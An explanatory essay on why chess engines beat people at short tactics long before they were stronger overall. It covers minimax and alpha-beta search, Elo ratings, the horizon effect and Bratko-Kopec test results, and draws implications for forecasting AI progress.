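# Why chess engines beat people at tactics long before they were stronger overall, and what that means for forecasting AI

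## What the claim says, and the chess terms it needs

A chess engine is a program that plays chess, with or without special hardware. Engines are now far stronger than any person, and the best-known milestone is the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess players often say that engines were good at calculating sharp positions long before they showed sound judgement. If they are right, chess is a well-documented case of machines passing people at one part of a task long before passing them at the whole, and it may help people forecast AI systems that are also good at some things and poor at others.

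On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, a user named gjm commented on *Play for a Cause* (2010), a post that proposed playing games for charity. gjm wrote that in chess "computers were better than humans at tactics long before they were better overall", whereas the Go programs of the time were not much good at anything. Another user, wedrifid, wondered what this could mean, since getting the tactics right seemed to be the point of the game. wedrifid suggested that engines might be good at thinking some number of moves ahead but bad at guessing how the resulting positions would look five moves after that. gjm agreed, but said five was probably too small.

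In a follow-up, gjm defined tactics as "stuff you can work out by searching", such as a sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. Strategy is what you can't work out that way, such as whether a pawn structure will turn out weak thirty moves later, so players rely on general principles and feel. gjm thought the border between the two depended on how well a player can search. With outrageously good search, strategy would become tactics, but no person or computer can look that far ahead in chess. A player whose search is merely very good can still win despite being somewhat worse at strategy, and gjm thought this was how computers generally won.

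If tactics is defined as whatever search can settle, then the better searcher is better at tactics by definition, and the claim means only that computers calculate faster than people. To test the claim, someone has to choose a set of tactical positions in advance and have both engines and people try them.

gjm's remark is purely historical. Engines passed people at tactics, and a long time went by before they passed people overall. A separate claim, which gjm did not make, concerns forecasting. It starts from sub-skills, the separable abilities that together produce performance on a task, and holds that once a machine is superhuman at some of them, its progress measured against people should look slower. Further gains at something people already lose at win few extra games, so the overall result has to wait for whatever lags. The historical claim could be true and this one false: an engine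 could lead at tactics for twenty years and gain on people at a constant rate the whole time.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, made an argument close to the second claim. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, observed that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed Kasparov. If general AI combines many narrow skills that each cross the human range at a different time, Grace argued, the combination probably won't cross much faster than the parts do. This argument is about how long the crossing takes, while the forecasting claim is about a change of pace partway through. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, which also published Grace's piece, puts the climb from beginner to superhuman level at about 49 years, and the climb from there to the highest level reached by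 2020 at about 11 more. Neither figure is evidence of a slowdown, since a steady climb can also take 49 years.

### How an engine chooses a move

Most engines combine a search, which examines possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. In some newer engines the evaluation function is a neural network, but the classic kind is a formula. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, offered one as an illustration, which can be written in terms of the differences between the two sides:

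$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta p - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

P is the position, and each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and p stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses. M is the number of legal moves. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more isolated pawn than Black, and five more legal moves. The score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +2, an advantage of two pawns for White. Shannon called the small coefficients rough estimates, and gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else.

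A formula like this gives a misleading score in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to capture one back, White is nine points ahead for only one move. Shannon proposed following the moves until the position is quiet and only then applying the formula.

Search depth is measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. Shannon drew a tree two plies deep in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The table below uses Shannon's worst cases, but the nine scores that produce them are made up for illustration.

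| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | +5 | −6 | −6 |

Black wants low scores, so the engine values each White move at the lowest number in its row. It then plays the move with the highest of those values, which is A. Move B has the most attractive outcome in the whole table, but Black has a reply that refutes it, and that is precisely the sort of thing search is good at catching. The procedure is called minimax. With $M_i$ for White's moves and $M_{ij}$ for Black's replies to each, the value of the position is

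$$\max_i \, \min_j \, f(M_{ij}M_iP)$$

and a deeper search carries on alternating maximum and minimum.

The engine doesn't need all nine scores. Once A has come out at +1, the reply worth −7 already makes B worse than A, so the engine can skip B's third reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, matters because the tree grows so fast. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which makes roughly a thousand combinations for one move by each side and about $10^{120}$ lines of play for a forty-move game. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimates that alpha-beta search alone cuts the effective number of branches per ply to about 6, and that riskier methods, which search unpromising moves less deeply, cut it to below 2.

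Even then the search has to stop somewhere, and the evaluation function must stand in for everything that happens later. These two parts of the engine roughly match gjm's distinction between tactics and strategy, since search does the tactics and whatever strategy the engine has is mostly in the evaluation. Regan describes a position that shows why the match is only rough. White can play a series of checks and captures and come out a bishop and a knight ahead. Black is not in check and has nothing to capture, so an engine may treat the position as quiet and score it at six or seven pawns in White's favour. Black then plays a quiet king move that attacks both pieces, wins one of them, and draws. An engine that stops just before the king move makes what looks like an error of judgement, but searching a few plies deeper would correct it by simple calculation.

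### Measuring overall strength

Overall strength means results in whole games, and the usual measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is $x$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

For a lead of 200 points, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so $p$ is 1/1.316, just under 76%. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, use a lookup table instead of the formula. The table gives 0.76 for any lead from 198 to 206 points.

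Players usually call someone a master from a rating of 2200, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2882, in May 2014, which would give him an expected score of about 90% against a 2500-rated grandmaster. The top players' ratings are closer together now. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Carlsen first in December 2026 at 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, which gives him an expected score of about 52% against either of them.

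The formula flattens as the lead grows. An engine that goes from level with its human opponents to 400 points above them raises its expected score from 50% to 91%, but the next 400 points raise it only to 99%. A graph of its percentage scores in games against people would show progress nearly stopping, even though the engine had gained just as many rating points as before. Forecasters therefore need to look at the rating to tell whether progress has really slowed.

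Ratings only compare players within a pool. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human scale, and that there have been only a low number of hundreds of notable human-computer games under tournament conditions in forty years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. Engine ratings above 3000 therefore depend heavily on games between engines. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, lists such ratings for the engine Stockfish, from about 1320 at its weakest setting to at least 3200 at its strongest, and describes them as approximate because they vary with hardware, version and time control.

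### What "superhuman" can mean

"Superhuman" is most useful when it means better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions. Writers do not all use it that way, even when they agree about a chess result. In 2024 Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of AI performance, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises. A system is "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms everyone. In the version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Stockfish is superhuman, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, is only a virtuoso. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, cites Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance.

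An AI can be superhuman and still lose some games to people. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its agent for an online strategy game superhuman based on four records: first place in every official weekly standing while the agent was playing, first place under every recalculated rating, a rating interval entirely above the rest of the field, and a significant lead over each of the two strongest people. The same agent won 69.6% of its games against people rated 100 or more, so good players still beat it fairly often.

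Thinking time can decide who is ahead. FIDE rates a slow game involving anyone at 2400 or above only if each player has at least 120 minutes for 60 moves, or two minutes a move. Results from much faster games may not carry over to games at that pace. Time also mattered outside chess when *PaperBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's model o1 with people with PhD-level training in machine learning at replicating published papers in that field. The model led in the early hours, but the people overtook it after 24 hours.

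Playing better than the champion is also a different threshold from doing so for the same money, and machines can cross them years apart. Deep Blue ran on special hardware, but within a few years, by Regan's account, ordinary computers and then smartphones could play at championship quality.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that human performance is also a moving target, because people become more capable as their technology and education improve. In chess, AI Impacts thinks the record human rating is likely higher than it would have been without engines, because top players can learn from them.

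### What would count as evidence

Testing the historical claim requires scores for engines and people on the same tactical positions and the same strategic positions, from the same years and with the same thinking time, along with their results in whole games. The human group must also stay the same throughout, because switching groups can make a long lag appear where there was none. Suppose an engine out-calculated club players in one decade and beat the world champion two decades later. If it was already winning whole games against club players in the first decade, the two-decade gap comes from the change of opponents.

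The forecasting claim also requires that engines' ratings against people rose more slowly after the tactical crossing than before it, and that the slowdown can't be explained by other causes, such as slower growth in computing power, less effort from programmers, or a distorted rating pool. These causes are hard to separate using match records. Experiments on engines can separate them better, because a programmer can add plies of search without changing the evaluation function.

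## Theory: why search gives tactics first and why overall gains then slow

In the paper that proposed the evaluation formula, Shannon credited a chess machine with four advantages over people. It calculates quickly. It makes no errors except those in its program, whereas people are "continually guilty of very simple and obvious blunders". It doesn't get lazy and play an instinctive move where the position calls for analysis. It also has no nerves, so it can't grow careless in a won game or defeatist in a lost one. Shannon credited people with flexibility, imagination, and the ability to generalise and learn. All four machine advantages help with calculation, but none helps the machine judge whether a quiet position is good.

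Shannon sketched two designs. A Type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. To look three moves ahead for each side, it must examine about a billion positions. Even at a million positions a second, a speed Shannon called very optimistic, it would take more than 16 minutes a move and still play weakly. People examine far fewer positions. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had masters think aloud, one chose a move after looking at 16 lines and 44 positions. A Type B program works more like the master, following checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet and skipping moves that look pointless. A good rule for skipping moves is hard to write, because a move that leaves a piece open to capture looks terrible but is sometimes the best one.

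Shannon expected a Type B program to play a fairly strong game, but some leading engines of the early 1980s searched without discarding moves. Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, began as a selective program. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, the time it saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and a faster computer let its programmers stop doing so. In 1982 Cray Blitz lost to Belle, a $17,000 machine from Bell Laboratories with special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. Belle could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

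### How far a full search reaches

Alpha-beta search made Type A practical. Because one refutation is enough to reject a move, the tree in the best case branches fully only at every other ply. With $b$ legal moves and a depth of $d$ plies, the number of final positions falls from $b^d$ to

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

which grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{b}$ per ply. For 35 legal moves that is roughly 6, in line with Regan's estimate. The saving is enormous. At 40 moves per position and a depth of 8 plies, a table on the Chess Programming Wiki gives 6.6 trillion positions without alpha-beta and 5.1 million with it. Real engines get close to the best case, because they try the most promising moves first. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts most strong game-playing programs within a small constant of it.

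The table below applies the factor of 6 to Belle's speed and to the 200 million positions a second that Schaeffer gives for Deep Blue in 1997. The exact formula gives up to twice as many positions, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Depth in plies | Positions | Time at Belle's speed | Time at Deep Blue's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 million | 10 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| 12 | 2.2 billion | 4 hours | 11 seconds |
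| 16 | 2.8 trillion | 200 days | 4 hours |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 700 years | 7 months |

Without alpha-beta, Belle would have needed more than five months to search the 8 plies in the first row. Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, but this speed let it search only about four plies deeper, or about 0.4 of a ply for each doubling of speed.

The estimate is fairly close for a real machine. Kasparov said the 1996 version of Deep Blue searched 100 million positions a second. At that speed, a three-minute search should reach about 13 plies. The Los Angeles Times' *Kasparov Bedevils Deep Blue With First Win* reported about 12 in an average position.

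A combination that wins a piece on White's fourth move is seven plies long, so Belle could check every possible defence in a couple of seconds and get the answer exactly right, provided the final position was quiet. If a pawn will become a fatal weakness in thirty moves, finding that out by search means looking about 60 plies ahead, through some 10⁴⁶ positions, which no plausible hardware could do. Belle could account for the pawn only through its evaluation function, perhaps by deducting half a pawn from the score.

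Short tactics therefore come first, but long tactics may not. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, described a 19-ply mating combination, starting with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion had played while facing 20 opponents at once. The best programs of 1974 searched about 5 plies and could not find it, yet Berliner believed that 99% of masters would. Almost every reply is forced, so the tree is more like a single line, which someone who suspects a mate can follow to the end. People could thus be worse than an engine at three-move tactics and better at ten-move tactics in the same year. Any date for when engines passed people at tactics depends on which positions the testers chose.

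Later engines avoided the growth shown in the table by becoming selective again. If pruning reduces the growth to a factor of 2 per ply, a 20-ply search covers only about a million positions, which would take less than seven seconds at Belle's speed. But the search is no longer complete, and Regan notes that an engine that searches most moves to only half the nominal depth may have to search twice as deep to find a subtle mate.

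### Why judgement lagged

Faster hardware lets an engine search deeper even if nobody understands chess any better. A classic evaluation function improves only when somebody states an idea about chess in exact form. This is harder than it sounds because, as Shannon pointed out, a person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, but a computer needs an explicit description of it with all its exceptions.

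*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder. When Shredder kept making a bad positional move, Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with it, hoping to program a fix. The player replied only that you just don't play like that. This judgement was probably sound, but it didn't give Meyer-Kahlen a rule he could program.

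The division of labour between search and evaluation was partly deliberate. Shannon wanted the evaluation function to cover advantages that last longer than the lines the machine calculates, such as weak pawns or a rook on an open file. He left out forks and discovered checks because the search would find them anyway. Klein writes that people were for a long time better than engines at evaluating and worse at searching, as one would expect from this design.

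### The horizon effect

Stopping a search at a fixed depth also causes errors. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this problem the horizon effect and traced the unpredictable mistakes to the way the stopping rule interacts with the evaluation function. The best-known example comes from Berliner's 1974 thesis, and Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, replays it in modern notation.

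White has a bishop on a4, and a Black pawn on b5 attacks it. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then another Black pawn advances to c4 and traps it. A human player can tell at a glance that the bishop is lost. Suppose an engine searches three plies and then follows only captures until the position is quiet. It compares these lines:

| Line | Result where the search stops | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
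| 1.Bb3 c4 2.any move | White loses the bishop, for a pawn at best | Black captures it |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | White has a knight in return for the bishop | Material stays roughly level |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | White is a pawn down and still has the bishop | 2...c4 traps the bishop |

Losing a pawn scores better than losing a bishop, so the engine plays 1.e5. The final check for captures ignores the pawn move to c4 because it isn't a capture. Black takes the free pawn, and the bishop is in as much danger as before. On the next move the engine may give up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until they had gone from well ahead to hopelessly lost. One remedy was to search the chosen line two plies further, but this exposes only threats that take one move to carry out.

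Berliner also described a version in which the engine takes an advantage too early. In one position, White can open the file on the edge of the board at any time, and Black can't prevent it. The right plan is to place the rooks behind the pawn before opening the file. An engine searching three plies opens it immediately, because a rook on an open file scores well where the search stops. Black then brings a rook to the other end of the file, and White loses most of the advantage. A chess teacher would call this a strategic error, but the shallow search helped cause it.

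### A model of the slowdown

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument that progress should slow. Suppose an engine plays a long series of games against one human opponent, and that perfect play would win every game. The engine loses 0.40 points a game to tactical errors and 0.30 to strategic errors, so it scores 0.30. Its programmers halve the tactical errors three times, then halve the strategic errors once. The last two columns convert the scores into rating points with the Elo formula.

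| Stage | Tactical cost | Strategic cost | Total cost | Score | Rating compared with opponent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% | −147 | |
| Tactical errors halved | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 147 |
| Halved again | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 60% | +70 | 70 |
| Halved a third time | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 65% | +108 | 37 |
| Strategic errors halved | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 80% | +241 | 133 |

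Three equal technical steps bring smaller and smaller gains, while the first improvement in strategy brings a large one. The gains also shrink in rating points, so the flattening of percentage scores doesn't fully explain the slowdown. An engine that made no tactical errors would still lose 0.30 points a game and would stand only 147 rating points above this opponent. If the programmers instead halved both kinds of error at every step, the gains would fall at first but then settle at about 120 rating points a step. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit in computer design, where speeding up one part of a program doesn't shorten the time the other parts take.

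Gains slow in the model only because strategy stays fixed while tactics improves. After the first step, strategic errors already do more damage than tactical ones. If programmers could reduce both kinds equally easily, they would switch to strategy at that point, and the small gains of 70 and 37 would never appear. So the argument also has to assume that strategy was harder to improve. That is plausible for the engines of the 1970s and 1980s, because evaluation functions were difficult to write.

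Real sub-skills can depend on each other more strongly than this. They are complementary when strength in one is worth little without strength in the other. Berliner's program CAPS-II is an example. It used chess concepts to search very selectively, and it solved some deep combinations that ordinary programs of the day could not. It still played poor games, partly because it lacked positional knowledge, and it failed some problems that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved. Berliner wrote that a chess program, "like a chain, hangs by its weakest link". If that were literally true, improving tactics would add nothing once strategy had become the weakest link.

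### When search does the work of strategy

Sub-skills can also be substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) notes that a player with perfect knowledge of a game wouldn't need to search, and one who could search every line to the end wouldn't need any knowledge. Actual programs for interesting games fall between these extremes and trade search against knowledge.

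One of Berliner's test positions later showed that search could replace strategy. It is an endgame in which White wins by walking the king around a group of pawns and attacking them from the other side. Berliner used it in 1974 to show that programs needed a global strategy, since a five-ply search would move the king to the centre without finding a way to use it there. Fifteen years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy asked participants in the world computer chess championship to try it. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) reports that every program solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds.

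This position is easier for search than most, though, because only the two kings and one pawn can move. The same few positions keep recurring, and the programs stored their results instead of searching them again. Two kings have at most 4,032 arrangements on a chessboard, far fewer than multiplying by 6 at each ply would give. Storing results saves much less in a crowded middlegame. McCarthy also observed that a person solves the problem differently, by choosing a destination for the king and checking that Black can't interfere. Starting the king further away would lengthen the win from 10 moves to 14 but make the problem no harder for a person.

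Something similar happened in a middlegame in February 1996, in the first game of Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue. The machine gave up a pawn, which damaged Black's pawn structure and opened the board. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov calls this a "wonderful and extremely human move" and says it stunned him, because computers weren't supposed to understand the long-term effects of pawn structure. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated as far as winning the pawn back six moves later, so what the world champion had taken for strategic judgement was tactics found by deep search. Six moves is about 12 plies, which matches the search depth newspapers were reporting.

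Deeper search also lets an engine punish more human mistakes, an effect the model above leaves out. A person's error only matters if the opponent finds the refutation, and with each extra ply the engine can find more refutations. An engine that makes almost no tactical errors can therefore still gain from deeper search, because its human opponents still make them.

Suppose each halving of tactical errors in the model also removes 0.05 points' worth of strategic errors, because the deeper search settles some questions that used to need judgement. The total points lost to errors then fall from 0.70 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and the gains are 182, 112 and 94 rating points. A fourth step brings 97, so the gains level off instead of shrinking towards zero. The figure of 0.05 is invented, like the others, but in this model search doesn't have to replace much judgement to remove most of the slowdown.

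### What each version predicts for ratings

If tactics and strategy are mainly complements, an engine's rating against people should climb quickly, slow once tactical errors have become rare, and then level off until somebody improves the evaluation function, at which point it should jump. The plateau should be lower against opponents who know the engine is weak at strategy, since they can choose positions that expose this. Kasparov did so for the rest of the 1996 match, trying to give Deep Blue nothing concrete to calculate towards, because without such a goal it "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". In the model, such an opponent raises the loss from the engine's strategic errors above 0.30.

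If search and evaluation are mainly substitutes, an engine's rating should keep rising with search depth even if its evaluation function stays the same. Its scores on strategic test positions should rise too, which makes this fairly easy to check. If they are mainly complements, those scores should hardly change.

Games between engines are a poor way to decide the matter. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that in matches between copies of one engine, the copy that searches a ply deeper scores roughly 80%. But both copies have the same evaluation function and misjudge the same positions, so neither is likely to steer for positions that the other misjudges, as Kasparov did against computers. Such matches probably overstate what an extra ply is worth against a strong human player.

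A bend in a graph of ratings by year is weak evidence for the complementary version unless search depth grew at a constant rate throughout. Searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by 6, which takes about 2.6 doublings of computer speed. If speed doubles at regular intervals, depth grows by a steady amount each year, and if every ply is worth the same number of rating points, the rating rises steadily too. When hardware progress slows, the rating curve bends even if tactics and strategy are perfect substitutes.

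In 1990, engine builders made opposite forecasts about deeper search. Regan quotes Berliner and colleagues, who concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who were building the machine that developed into Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts.

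## Test positions: engines scored on tactics and strategy separately

In 1982 Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec, AI researchers at the University of Edinburgh, published a test that gives engines and people separate scores for tactics and strategy. Chess programmers used it for more than a decade. Kopec was also a strong player who later became an International Master, one rank below grandmaster.

The Bratko-Kopec test has 24 positions. Twelve are tactical, and in the other twelve the best move is a lever. *Test, Evaluate, and Improve Your Chess* (Kopec and Terrie, 2013) defines a lever as a pawn move that offers to trade the pawn and thereby improves its own side's pawn structure or damages the opponent's. The test uses levers to measure strategy because Bratko and Kopec believed that calculation could not make up for missing chess knowledge in these positions. Players get two minutes per position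 and may list up to four moves in order of preference. They score one point if their first choice is correct, and a half, a third or a quarter if the correct move is their second, third or fourth choice.

Bratko and Kopec predicted that strong programs would outscore people of the same rating on the tactical half of their test. They expected the programs to find a pawn lever only when it also won material within the search depth.

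### One position of each kind

In one of the easiest tactical positions, from a game played in 1974, Black has a queen on d6, a bishop on d7 and a rook on d8. White's king is on c1. Black moves the queen to d1 with check, and White's only legal reply is to take it with the king. The bishop then moves to g4, so that both it and the rook give check. White must move the king to c1 or e1, and either way the rook gives checkmate on d1.

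The line is five plies long. An engine that stopped after two would count a lost queen and reject the line, but if the number of positions grows sixfold with each ply, Belle could search all five in about a twentieth of a second.

The lever example comes from a 1932 match game between Efim Bogoljubow and Rudolf Spielmann. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Bratko-Kopec Test* shows the position, in which each side has two rooks, a knight and six pawns. White advances a pawn from d4 to d5, where Black takes it. White then pushes another pawn to e5, attacking a rook, and when the rook retreats, White's knight moves to d4.

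White is now a pawn down. In return, White's rooks control the open c-file, the knight has a strong central post, and Black's new pawn on d5 blocks Black's own rooks. None of this wins anything in the next few moves, so an engine will choose the line only if its evaluation function gives these advantages enough weight.

Marsland's *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* lists the moves that 21 programs chose in each position, mostly from information that entrants supplied for the 1989 world computer championship. All 21 found the queen sacrifice, and none found the pawn sacrifice. In the second position, eight programs moved the king to f3 and seven pushed the e-pawn straight away.

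### Scores from 1981 to 1993

Marsland also reprints the scores of the 12 programs that took the test in 1981. Benn and Kopec, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, tested six more in a study published in 1993, and proposed a measure of how far a program leans towards tactics:

$$B = \frac{12\,(T - L)}{S}$$

T is the tactical score, L the lever score and S their sum. B, the bias toward tactics, is zero for an even split and 12 for a program that solves only tactical positions. M.Chess, the top scorer of the six, solved all 12 tactical positions and 3 levers, so its bias is 12 × 9 / 15 = 7.2. The table gives each group's averages, calculated from the individual scores, and the scores of three notable programs. Deep Thought was the predecessor of Deep Blue.

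| Programs | Tactical, out of 12 | Lever, out of 12 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 programs, 1981 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Belle, 1981 | 11 | 7.25 | 2.5 |
| Average of 21 programs, 1989 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Deep Thought, 1989 | 11 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Average of 6 programs, 1993 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| M.Chess, 1993 | 12 | 3 | 7.2 |

All six programs in the 1993 study did better on tactics, and so did 20 of the 21 in Marsland's data. The exception, Shess, solved five positions of each kind. The bias figure is unreliable for very weak programs, though. One cheap machine in the 1981 group solved one tactical position and no lever positions, so a single move gave it the maximum bias of 12.

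Both averages nearly doubled between 1981 and 1989, but this is poor evidence that faster search improved strategy. The 1981 group included several weak home machines, and by 1989 programmers had had years to teach their programs about levers.

Belle and Deep Thought make a better comparison, since both were among the best engines of their day. Their scores are almost the same, although Marsland had no doubt that the 1989 programs with scores like Belle's were stronger players than Belle had been. A score of 11 out of 12 on the tactical half left almost no room for improvement, but Deep Thought did slightly worse than Belle on the levers, where there was plenty of room.

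Stronger play without a better lever score fits neither pure complements nor pure substitutes. However, there are only twelve lever positions, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. The scoring also differed. Belle's score includes partial credit for lower-ranked choices, whereas Marsland in 1989 counted a single move per position for each program.

### How people did

These scores show that engines were better at tactical positions than at levers, but not that they were better than people at tactics, because people may have found the tactical positions easier too. The 1982 study also tested 35 people. Kopec and Terrie report that club players rated 1400 to 1900 should score 5 to 10 in total, experts 10 to 14 and masters 15 to 19. Players below master level also generally did better on the tactical half, while at master level and above most of the improvement came from levers.

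In Kopec and Terrie's summary of the 1982 comparison, programs scored relatively higher on tactics than people of the same rating. A 1986 follow-up by Kopec, Monty Newborn and W. Yu, reprinted in the book, gives separate scores that allow a check of this claim. Forty-four people took a test of ten tactical and ten lever positions, with two minutes per position. Entrants in the 1983 world computer championship took two such tests, one made up almost entirely of the original positions and one of new ones. The 1986 study does not specify which set the people worked on individually, so the table gives the programs' averages for both.

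| Rating | People: tactical / lever | Programs, old positions: tactical / lever | Programs, new positions: tactical / lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1599 | 1.9 / 1.3 (8 people) | 6.3 / 2.7 (3 programs) | 3.3 / 2.7 (5 programs) |
| 1600–1799 | 3.3 / 2.7 (12 people) | 7.1 / 5.7 (3 programs) | 4.8 / 4.2 (3 programs) |
| 1800–1999 | 4.0 / 4.6 (11 people) | 7.0 / 3.5 (3 programs) | 5.0 / 3.3 (3 programs) |
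| 2000–2199 | 4.4 / 4.2 (11 people) | none | none |
| 2200–2399 | 7.0 / 8.5 (1 person) | 9.0 / 5.3 (Belle) | 7.3 / 6.3 (Belle) |

The programs beat people of the same rating on tactics wherever the table allows a comparison. Below 1800 they also did better on pawn levers, which suggests that the format favoured machines in general or that the programs' estimated ratings were too low. From 1800 upwards they were ahead on tactics and behind on levers, as Bratko and Kopec had predicted, but this part of the table rests on three programs, plus Belle, which was compared with a single person.

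By 1983, engines were probably better at short tactical problems than people of about the same overall strength. The evidence is mixed on whether they were better than the best people. The strongest person in the study, rated above 2500, scored 8 on tactics and 9 on levers. Belle scored above 8 on tactics in the old positions and below 8 in the new ones.

Results for individual positions show the same pattern. Kopec and Terrie report the success rates of 32 people, from beginners to players rated 2000, on the original test. Only 16% found a rook sacrifice that Paul Keres had played against Max Euwe in 1948, and the same share found a lever that prepares a blockade of Black's pawns. But among Marsland's programs, 20 of 21 found the sacrifice and only 3 found the lever.

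The people had an advantage in this comparison, because the analysis gave them full credit if any of their four choices was the right move. They were also much weaker players than the best programs, so the difference between the two positions matters more than the programs' lead on the first. The lever in an endgame that Alexander Alekhine played in 1926 doesn't fit the pattern, because 18 of the 21 programs found it but only 25% of the people did.

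In the hardest tactical position, the key move is a bishop sacrifice that wins material a few moves later. One of the 35 people in the 1982 study found it, and by 1989, 11 of the 21 programs could find it. Kopec and Terrie doubt that people missed it for lack of calculation, since the position offers several natural moves and the winning one is so unusual that most people probably never considered it. An engine that examines every legal move can't overlook one this way.

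Engines did much worse when the positions called for longer thought. In another experiment from the 1986 study, 22 people and two programs tried sets of positions chosen to suit different thinking times. On the 30-second set, the programs scored 40 to 50%, about the same as people rated 2000 to 2299. On the four-minute set, the same people scored 47%, but no program scored more than 5%. Kopec, Newborn and Yu attributed the failures to deep strategic ideas and unusual sacrifices. The program OSTRICH did not do significantly better on seven processors than on one.

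### Objections to the test

Critics complained that 24 positions were too few, and that tactics and levers leave out much of chess. Marsland accepted both points and concluded that the test was not good enough to estimate a program's strength, though it could help programmers find gaps in their programs' knowledge. Benn and Kopec replied that the test ranked their programs in the same order as the Swedish rating list, which drew on hundreds of games per program. However, only four of their six programs were on that list.

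When Benn and Kopec converted test scores into ratings, the results were 173 to 262 points higher than the Swedish ratings. The two scales may have different starting points, and Benn and Kopec suggested adjusting the conversion. The test ratings would also be higher if engines were better at solving isolated positions than at playing whole games.

Kopec and Terrie give two reasons why programs might score higher on test positions than people who would beat them in a real game. The first is that the test allows a flat two minutes per position, which hurts people more than machines because a master in a real game can spend twenty minutes on a critical move and then play the next few instantly. The second, which they credit to Bratko, is that a series of individually good moves may belong to different plans and achieve little together, so a person who follows one plan with slightly worse moves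 may get further.

Tuning is a more serious problem, because the positions were public and programmers used them to improve their programs. Kopec, Newborn and Yu suspected that this had raised some scores on the old positions. The ten programs tested on both sets averaged 7.0 on tactics and 4.1 on levers with the old positions, but 4.7 and 3.6 with the new ones. The gap between tactics and levers shrank from 2.9 points to 1.0.

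Tuning may explain part of this drop, but the new tactical positions were also harder. On Kopec and Terrie's difficulty scale of 1 to 4, the tactical positions in their published version of the new set average 3.2 and the levers 2.5. Marsland granted that tuning could spoil the test as a measurement, but thought it had also been useful. Programmers had learned from the levers how much pawn structure matters, and the harder tactical positions had led to methods for searching forced lines more deeply.

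Engines did much better on the tactical half of the original test, and the evidence from people suggests this was not simply because that half was easier. Kopec and Terrie's difficulty ratings add up to 31 for the tactical half and 29 for the levers. Of the nine positions on which the 32 people scored below 30%, five were tactical and four were levers.

Some of the lever positions are doubtful tests of strategy. Three of the twelve account for 55 of the 116 correct solutions that Marsland's programs found on levers. Two of these three are endgames with few pieces, where programs can search further ahead, and Kopec and Terrie concede that the solution to the third is arguably a very tactical move. The programs may therefore have been even weaker at strategy than their lever scores suggest.

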